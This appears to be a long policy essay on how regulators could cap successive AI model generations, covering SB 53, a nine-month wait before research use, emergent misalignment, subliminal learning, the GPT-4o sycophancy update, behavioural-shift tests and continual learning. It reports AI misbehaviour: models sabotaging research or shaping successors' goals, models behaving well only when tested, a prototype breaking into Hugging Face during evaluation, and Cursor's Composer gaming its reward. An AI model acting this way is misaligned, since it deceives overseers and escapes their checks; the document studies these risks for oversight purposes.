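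California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before a developer began training, while SB 53 attaches its main duties to deployment, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, lists dropping this requirement among the concessions to opponents. If a developer produced a new private generation every month, a quarterly summary could cover three models, the first of which would already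 have helped to build the other two.

Distillation could keep even the released model from being covered by SB 53. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a student model can have frontier capabilities even if its own training uses too little compute for the law to apply. If the developer kept the teacher model private, it would not have to publish a transparency report for either model.

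### First use for AI research

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule for when a model may begin to work on AI research, a date that release counts do not record. Companies could use a model for that work only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model finished on January 1 could start on October 1, and the company could sell it to the public in the meantime.

The delay is meant to postpone when the AI models doing a company's research become capable enough to sabotage it or to shape the next model's aims to match their own. It would also probably reverse the usual order of deployment, so that the public got a model before the company could use it to build another. In the example, a release in March would give outside users and researchers seven months to find the model's faults.

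The AI Futures Project also expects the rule to matter most if AI progress becomes very fast, which is when it would be most needed. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles 2.5 times in nine months, growing by a factor of about 5.7. With a nine-month delay, if the best model can do tasks that take people 27 hours, the best one eligible for research can do tasks that take them a little under five hours. If the doubling time fell by half, there would be five doublings in nine months, and the gap would grow to a factor of 32. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule too, since they would expect it to be only a small burden.

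In the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, the nine-month rule leads to faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high levels, than its main alternative. That alternative would require companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers and for published safety research. The group thinks a late slowdown is more valuable because the dangers are greater by then and the available models are more useful for safety work. It still considers the nine-month rule inferior to a well-run system of risk assessments, which could slow a company down only when its models were dangerous. It describes all these proposals as tentative.

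Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the nine-month rule delays models without limiting their number. After the first nine months, a developer that finished a model every week could start using a new one for AI research every week. To turn the rule into a cap, drafters would have to limit how many models developers may start using for AI research in a year, counting each model when it is first used that way.

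First internal use fits the purpose of a cap better than the events considered so far, because reviewers want to examine each model before it helps build the next one. The developer also controls the date, so it can give notice and wait for the review to finish. The model counts whatever its name, and even if it is labelled a preview or kept private. But outsiders can't easily confirm when first internal use happens, because it takes place entirely on the company's own computers.

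### How auditors would check it

Auditors would have to judge whether what a model does counts as carrying out or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration". In its proposal, the auditors would be either staff of a government agency or outsiders with access like an employee's, which METR already has at Anthropic. They could use AI systems to read the logs and then wipe those systems' memories to protect trade secrets.

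Many tasks would be easy to classify, such as writing code for a training run, which counts, or answering a customer's tax question, which does not. But one coding assistant may repair both the company's billing page and its training software, and a repair to a shared library helps both. It seems easier to control access than to judge each task. The company would keep a list of approved models, identified by the hashes of their weights, and let only those models reach the code, data and chips it uses for AI research. Auditors could then check the list and the access logs, and sample tasks to look for research done elsewhere.

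Exceptions would need more care. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Reviewers can't examine a model without running it, so a rule with no exception for testing would defeat its own purpose. But a developer could "test" a new model by having it improve a real training method, then keep the result. An auditor could treat a test as research as soon as anything the model produced went into another model. Testing can also be dangerous in itself, as when OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

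Safety research is harder to separate from capability research because much of it also makes models more capable. One of the group's solutions is to set aside a share of computing power for safety research and require the company to publish the results. Newer models could not be used for safety research outside that share. A company would gain little by hiding capability research there, because its rivals could read the results.

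A developer might also move the work outside the company by buying training data or software that a supplier made with the developer's newest public model. The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem in its proposal on computing power, under which companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A limit on research use would need the same ban, extended to code and experimental results.

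### Whether an update restarts the clock

The nine-month rule depends on when a model finished training, and the AI Futures Project does not settle whether later training changes that date. If a model finishes training on January 1 and the developer trains it further on September 30, a day before it becomes eligible, the nine months could be counted from either date.

If no update restarts the clock, the developer can finish a modest model, wait nine months and then give it a huge amount of reinforcement learning. The model that starts work on October 1 would count as old but would effectively be new. The developer could also fine-tune the older model on answers from its newest one, which would pass much of the newest model's ability to a model that is allowed to do research.

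A clock that restarted after every update would close that route but penalise repairs. A developer that discovered on September 30 that its model could leak passwords could not fix the fault and use the repaired model the next day. The penalty would be limited, because the developer could keep using the unrepaired version, with filters outside the weights to guard against the fault, until the repaired version became eligible. But its research would then run for nine months on a model with a known defect.

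A compromise would restart the clock only for large updates. Drafters could use the one-third compute threshold or a seven-point gain in capability, and measure either against the version that last completed the wait, so that small updates add up. Any training on the outputs of a newer model could also restart the clock, however small the update. Repairs would then rarely trigger a new wait. But a small update can change what a model tends to do with its skills while leaving the skills almost unchanged, and under this compromise the altered model could be used to develop its successor without a new wait.

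## Counting changes in a model's values

If a succession cap is meant to let people check whether each new model still has the values its developer intended, the most direct approach is to count changes in the model's values. "Values" here means a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives, flatters or seeks control. Researchers call a model misaligned when those tendencies conflict with what its developer wants.

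### When training sets a model's dispositions

Developers have mostly tried to shape values in post-training, assuming that pretraining yields a capable but fairly neutral model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested that assumption by pretraining four versions of a small model, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to the model's own.

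The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. This fell to 9% when documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the data. Random guessing would score 50%, so the first version may have had no firm disposition, but the second clearly did. The gap remained after identical post-training, when the two versions scored 34% and 9% with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Most of the benefit came from the last tenth of base training, so a developer could probably get it by retraining an existing base model instead of training a new one from scratch.

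Post-training can also change the values a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during post-training, and recorded whether each answer was for, against or neutral. Fine-tuning on example answers changed these stances early. In one small Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of fine-tuning. Different examples made the same model more supportive of immigration.

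The next stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, usually changed its values less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the usually small effect to the data, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values. When they built a dataset in which those values clearly differed, this stage changed the model's values too.

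A value-based count therefore can't exempt any stage of training. Reviewers also can't rely on a test of the base model. Tice and colleagues also trained a version on extra stories of misbehaving AI, and it behaved slightly worse than the ordinary version as a base model but better after post-training.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that a small update on one subject could change a model's behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole, without any warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects. If each example was 500 tokens long, the training set totalled 3 million tokens, about one five-millionth of what leading models then used in pretraining. No workable compute threshold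 would have caught an update that small.

This effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

The misalignment rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing interesting answers, but 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

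Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training a model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance produced it, while good advice on the same subjects left the model aligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced it. They traced the effect largely to an internal pattern they called a "toxic persona", which is most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and training on bad answers strengthens the bad ones.

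*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) discusses another explanation, that new training partly overwrites the earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found a similar one in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But the persona account doesn't easily explain one of Zhang and colleagues' results either. Fine-tuning on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum caused broad misalignment even when the researchers used only the most upvoted answers, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

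The effect also varies across models. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both training runs, which differed only in their random seed. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four large model families it covers.

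Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, so this doesn't contradict a threshold at 200 billion weights for insecure code. The two newest models changed least. One of them hardly changed at all, although its unusual design may have made the fine-tuning method less effective.

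So a drafter can't assume in advance whether the effects of a narrow update will spread. The experiments show that two updates of the same size, on the same subject, can have very different effects on a model's values. Even two checkpoints from one run can differ. In one run of Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model, misalignment appeared only after the eighth of 40 training steps, by which time the model had learned 93% of the task. Stopping there would have avoided the problem, but someone would have had to test for misalignment to know when to stop.

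### Subliminal learning and lineage

Training data can also carry a trait that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. In their experiments, this worked when both models shared a base model but not when they came from different ones.

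The mathematical explanation is that if a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, then under certain conditions any training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Later experimental results are mostly consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between two unrelated model families in either direction.

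Skills can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student built on the same base model improved at letter counting by up to 32.5 percentage points after training on those answers, but a student from another model family did not improve.

The evidence on when subliminal learning occurs is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in the open-weight models they studied, it appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports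 transfer between base models that did not share starting weights, pretraining data or architecture.

For a succession cap, the lineage record should therefore list every model whose outputs went into training, even when the outputs look harmless and the developer has filtered them. Several rounds of training may matter more than one, since *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that in some cases a transmitted preference grew stronger from the first round of alignment training to the second. Inspectors with access to the weights may also be able to check for hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify them from the change in a student model's weights, without the training data.

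Pretraining from random weights probably weakens this hidden channel, which is one advantage of starting over, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model's values are independent of an earlier model's. The earlier model may have written part of the new pretraining data, and ordinary text can pass on values openly, as the experiment with stories about AI showed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

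The best-known update to make a released model behave worse is OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o. OpenAI began rolling out the new version in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

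OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

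The update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

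By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

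OpenAI then changed how it reviews updates. One lesson it drew was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user tests look good. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

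The update involved no new pretraining run or name. But a count based on changes in values would have included it only if the tests had covered sycophancy, and the developer's own tests did not.

### Designing a behavioural comparison

To count changes in values, an examiner needs a fixed set of behavioural tests, a way to measure the difference between two models, and a threshold. The examiner would run the tests on the last reviewed model and the new one under the same conditions.

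Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, devised a test for almost this situation, in which a regulator has certified a model and wants to know whether it still behaves the same way. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for, say, toxicity. The examiner in effect bets on being able to tell the models apart by their scores. Starting with one unit of money, the examiner's wealth W changes after each prompt:

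Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the old and new models' scores, φ is a function trained on earlier answers to tell the two apart, and ε is the amount of change the examiner will tolerate. If the true difference is no larger than ε, the chance that W ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The examiner can therefore stop and declare a change as soon as it does. In the experiments, a few hundred prompts were often enough.

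The result depends on the threshold ε. Richter and colleagues first set it to the difference they measured between two sampling settings of the same model. At that threshold, the test flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. A cap that used it would count nearly every update as a new model.

It is also better to measure several behaviours than one. Domingues and colleagues track eight, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

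Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r and r′ are the rates of bad behaviour before and after. A rise from 10% to 28% gives Δ = 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2. They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had scored the same on the eight questions from *Emergent Misalignment*. In the typical pair, at least one behaviour differed by 0.28, about four times what a different sample of test questions would produce. An average can hide such a difference, so a cap should look at the largest change in any one behaviour.

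The threshold must exceed the variation between training runs, which is larger than the variation between samples of answers. Suppose a developer repeats the post-training of its last reviewed model with several random seeds, and the runs' scores on a behaviour have a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028. To keep the chance of any false alarm across eight behaviours near 5%, the examiner needs a threshold of about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.07. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the threshold would rise to about 0.18, as large as the average shift in discrimination that Domingues and colleagues found after training on insecure code.

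### Error, hidden behaviour and disputed definitions

Estimating that variation takes a lot of compute. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If post-training takes a quarter as much compute as pretraining, as the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 implied, five repeats would take more compute than the original pretraining run. Yet the differences between runs can be large. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model twice, misalignment rose by 1 point on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2 with the other, and only the second result was statistically significant.

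A model may also behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for them as Python code. They also repeated the original experiment's "educational" control with the newer GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the questions resembled the training prompts.

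These models only had to respond to cues in the prompt. A model that recognised a test could behave well throughout it, and no threshold would correct for that. Examiners could make tests harder to recognise by drawing prompts from real use and from the new training data. They could also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona pattern become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on their misalignment tests.

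Another weakness of a fixed set of tests is that it covers only what its designers thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that search for differences nobody has named in advance. In one such method, from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads roughly 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models, which the researchers then check statistically on other prompts. Such a search might have found GPT-4o's flattery, but someone would still have had to decide whether it mattered.

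People disagree about which differences in values should count. Bhatia and colleagues measure opinions on public issues. Wang and colleagues measure malice and illegality, but deliberately leave out a stated desire for more power. Reviewers would surely want to know about such a desire in a model that will help build its successor. As with capability tests, the developer shouldn't be the only one choosing the tests and shouldn't see all the questions in advance.

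### Safety fixes

Many people who update models would object that most small updates are harmless or corrective, and that counting them would delay repairs. The evidence supports the first claim. Training on good advice and secure code did not cause broad misalignment in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and the harmless control datasets that Domingues and colleagues used had almost no effect. Delayed repairs are also a real danger. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If all five had changed its behaviour enough to count, a cap of four a year would have blocked the fifth, even if it was a fix.

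A repair can change behaviour as much as the fault did. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and cut its misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. A test that counts change in either direction would count that improvement towards the developer's limit. The rule could instead count only changes for the worse, and it should never count a return to the last reviewed version, like the one OpenAI made. Where a repair improves one behaviour and worsens another, the developer could release the repaired model at once but keep it from being used for AI research until reviewers have examined it.

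Repairs still need some testing, because a repair may only hide the fault. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment at first seemed to disappear after a few good examples, but this was largely an effect of the length of the answers in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and gave them up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt looked like a coding task.

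## Models whose weights keep changing

All the counts so far compare two finished models, the last one that people reviewed and a newer one. But some developers now keep training a model while people use it, and replace its weights every few hours.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an extreme case. A company builds a model, Agent-2, that never finishes training. Every day the company trains it on material that the previous day's version produced and puts the updated weights into service. No single update makes Agent-2 a new model, but after a year it would have little in common with the original version. Real companies use some of the same methods commercially.

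### Five practices with one name

People use the term "continual learning" for at least five practices, which leave different traces for an inspector to count.

The most familiar case is the rolling update, in which the developer trains a new checkpoint privately and swaps it in under the old name, as OpenAI did several times with GPT-4o. Frontier developers also give new names to quite small updates. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to reports collected by the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). Whether or not the name changes, each swap introduces a new set of weights with its own hash and adds an entry to the company's deployment log.

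Reinforcement learning on live use turns customers' reactions into training data within hours. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this. OpenAI has also trained on users' ratings, but no leading developer appears to have announced that it updates a flagship model this way several times a day. An inspector could count the checkpoints, or measure the compute or the amount of user data.

Some experimental models change part of their weights during a single task. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. When the model processes surprising text, the memory network adjusts its weights to store it. Hope, a later design from the same researchers, can change almost all of its weights, some often and others rarely. The largest versions had 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, according to the 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*,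 which found no frontier model with this ability. One obstacle is cost, because a company normally serves many users from a single set of weights and can't do that if each user's copy is different. The changes may also vanish when the task ends, so an inspector could count only the states that someone saved.

Small add-on weights, usually made with the LoRA method, adapt a model to one customer without changing the shared weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that Google's cloud platform lets customers tune Gemini models this way. Each add-on is a separate file, about as large as a short phone video, and an inspector can hash it like any other set of weights.

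Written memory does not change a model's weights. ChatGPT and Claude both store notes about their users separately from the model and read them when needed. The model's hash stays the same, so only the notes show that anything has changed.

Developers mostly freeze a deployed model's weights because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The problem was still unsolved in September 2026. That month, Beren Millidge, the technical chief of the AI company Zyphra, said in an interview with Patel that continual learning might never be solved (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

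Models can get better with practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially on a test in which a model plays the same board game ten times. This doesn't require changing the weights, because a model can also improve by keeping notes.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward. A suggestion that the programmer accepts earns 0.75, one that the programmer rejects costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

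0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make suggestions only when that chance is above 25%. The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The training method needs data from the current model, so after each change to the weights, Cursor has to release the changed model to users before it can calculate the next change. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The method therefore depends on frequent updates, and a rule that required weeks between them would in effect ban it.

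Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, has a longer cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can deploy a better version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Both intervals are the company's own figures.

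A count of base models would miss all of this. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Composer also learned two habits that Cursor didn't want, neither of which needed a large update. At first the company threw away any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

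### Why reviewers need frozen weights

Safety testing depends on freezing a model's weights. The developer freezes them after training, has people test the model and then deploys it. The test results apply to the deployed model because its weights are identical to the tested model's. If the weights keep changing, the public uses a series of later models instead of the one that was tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. It becomes better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Users who object to a refusal usually have honest purposes, so learning from user satisfaction teaches CodeBot to refuse less.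 It may also learn to recognise formal tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. These changes can happen without an attack or a decision by the developer.

New learning can also overwrite CodeBot's training to refuse harmful requests, because both are stored in the same weights. A model that learns from every conversation can also learn from the tests, which complicates constant testing. The Initiative suggests that regulators could require detailed logs of what a model learned, or limit how far it may change before a new evaluation. It also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a part of the network that doesn't change. It considers none of these ideas fully developed.

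Test results do go out of date, as the argument says, but Cursor's experience suggests that reviewers would still have a fixed version of the model to examine. Composer learns in steps, and its weights don't change between them. Anyone with access could copy a checkpoint and test the copy with learning switched off, so the live model wouldn't be trained on the tests. But there would be too many checkpoints to test. At one every five hours, about 200 would appear during a six-week review.

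A company could avoid some of the problem by letting the public version keep learning from customers while using a frozen snapshot that people had reviewed for its own AI research. Live training doesn't require access to the code and chips that produce the next model. The company would also have to keep the public version's outputs out of the next model's training data, or the next model would pick up what the public version had learned.

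### Adding up compute

If a developer wants to use the changing version for research, a cap needs a way to convert continuous change into a whole number of new models. The simplest way is to add up the compute.

Suppose a base model took 10²⁶ operations to train. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less, according to remarks by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Suppose also that the developer updates the model daily, using 0.2% of the original compute each time. Each update then takes 2 × 10²³ operations, enough to keep about 5,800 H100 chips busy all day at 40% of their peak speed. After n days, the updates add up to 0.2n% of the original compute.

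Under the one-third rule, the total passes the limit on day 167, when it reaches 33.4%. A far stricter policy might stop frontier training and let developers retrain existing models each year with only one hundredth of the original compute. The developer would use up its allowance on day 5 and could make no more updates until the next year.

| Rule | First limit reached | Counted events in 365 days |
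|---|---|---|
| One third of original compute, with a reset | Day 167 | 2 |
| 15% of original compute, with a reset | Day 76 | 4 |
| One hundredth of original compute a year | Day 5 | None, because updates stop |
| Every 90 days, whatever the compute | Day 90 | 4 |

Real live training may use less compute than this. Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If a model of that size trained on five billion tokens every five hours, it would use about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations a day. That would be 0.08% of the original training compute if its base model had learned from 30 trillion tokens. The running total would pass one third of the original compute on day 417, after about 2,000 checkpoints. Cursor says only "billions" of tokens, so the true daily compute could be several times higher or lower.

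Drafters would have to decide whether the total includes the compute used in customers' sessions, since the tokens that the model produces there later become training data. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. The developer would argue against including the sessions because it had to serve the customers anyway. If the 0.2% in the example covers only training, including the sessions moves the first count from day 167 to about day 125.

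A running total of training compute can also change a model's legal status while people are using it, because California's SB 53 counts later training too. A model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations starts below the state's threshold of 10²⁶. If each daily update added 0.2% of the original compute, the model would cross the threshold on day 126, even if the developer hadn't launched or named a new model.

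Compute is a poor guide when a developer changes weights without training. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes an AI agent that inspects a network, guesses which weights to alter, edits them directly and keeps the edits that work. On the system that finds images for Pinterest's search, a few such edits raised the share of relevant items among the first ten results by up to 15 percentage points, while an ordinary update to that system gains only around 1%. The edits took about a quarter of the chip time of a full fine-tuning run. The network had 147 million weights and was not a language model, so the method may not work on frontier models. But a rule that counted only "training" might not cover such edits, so it would be safer to define an update as any change to the weights.

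### Counting days or distance

Elapsed time is easier to check than compute. If a new generation begins every 90 days, nobody has to audit a training log to know when the next review is due. But the period stays the same however fast the model changes. If a developer uses 0.2% of the original training compute on updates each day, the updates add up to 18% over 90 days. A developer that raised the daily figure to 1% would do five times as much training in the same period.

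Measured distance takes the opposite approach and ignores how the developer spent its time and chips. The examiner keeps the last reviewed snapshot and checks how far the current model has moved from it. Since shuffling a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs, it is better to compare outputs. A standard measure, called KL divergence, is

D = average over prompts of Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

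where q(y) is the probability that the reviewed snapshot gives to each possible next token y, and p(y) is the probability from the current model. D is zero if the two models agree on every prompt, and it grows as they diverge.

Distance and compute can give very different counts of new generations for the same training. Suppose each day's update moves a model's weights by one unit, and a new generation begins 30 units from the start. If every update pushes in the same direction, the model gets there in 30 days. If the directions are random, the typical distance after n days is only √n, so it takes about 900 days. Total compute over the same number of days would be the same in both cases. This favours distance, since a model whose weights have returned to where they started doesn't need another full review.

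An average over prompts can hide a rare but serious change. If D is 5, a large difference in behaviour, on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the others, the average is 0.0005. Examiners would need to choose prompts close to the work they worry about, such as AI research, and also test the model's capabilities and behaviour.

Pretraining loss, the measure of progress that frontier labs were discussing at the end of 2026, would not help here. It measures how badly a base model predicts text, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on it. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so a model could learn from users for years without changing it. That could matter a great deal if, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think plausible in *Analysis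 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of other learning systems have found a way to avoid judging every update. They approve a range of changes before the changes happen.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company sells a high-risk AI system such as one that screens job applicants. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the company determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. There is no record yet of how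 well this works, because the amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems before those duties took effect.

The maker of a medical device normally needs fresh permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for a device that uses AI should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It should also state whether updates will happen automatically and whether they will differ between sites. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test.

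US law also keeps the original device as the baseline. If another company later seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent, it must compare the product with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, so approved updates can't gradually shift the standard for new products.

The FDA began accepting such plans before Congress gave it explicit authority. Its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software cites a program that guides users through heart ultrasound scans, which the agency authorised with a change plan in February 2020. That authorisation doesn't show how safe updates under such plans have been. A planned change needs no new application, so it produces no new public filing. A succession cap that allowed such plans should therefore require a short report on every update.

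Under such a cap, a developer might get advance approval to train a model daily on programmers' feedback. The plan could require that the updates use less than a third of the original training compute in total, raise capability by less than seven points, and worsen no tested behaviour by more than a set amount. Updates within those limits would not count toward the cap, but the first to exceed any of them would count as a new model.

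A heart scanner has one intended use, so its maker can list what will change, but nobody can list what millions of users will teach a general-purpose model. A plan for such a model would therefore have to limit the results of training instead of describing the changes. It would also have to be narrow, because a plan that approved "improvements in helpfulness" would have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

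### Slow drift, resets and notes

Here too, examiners should compare each version with the last reviewed snapshot, because comparing it only with the previous day's version could miss slow drift. Daily testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one passes 50% after 14 days. The betting test by Richter and colleagues avoids this problem because its 5% limit on the risk of a false alarm applies to the whole sequence of prompts, however long the examiner continues.

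After a review, the running total should restart from the day of the snapshot rather than the day the review ends. In the worked example, reviewers take a snapshot on day 167 and finish with it on day 209. By then the live model has had another 42 updates, worth 8.4% of the original compute, which nobody has examined. Restarting the total from zero on day 209 would leave out those updates and move the second count from day 334 to day 376, so the developer would use one unit in the first year instead of two.

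A developer might also ask for reviews early. If every review resets the total, the developer could submit a snapshot every 166 days, just below the limit, and never use a unit. Reviewers would see every version they needed to, but the cap would no longer limit how often the model was replaced. An early review should therefore either use a unit or leave the total unchanged.

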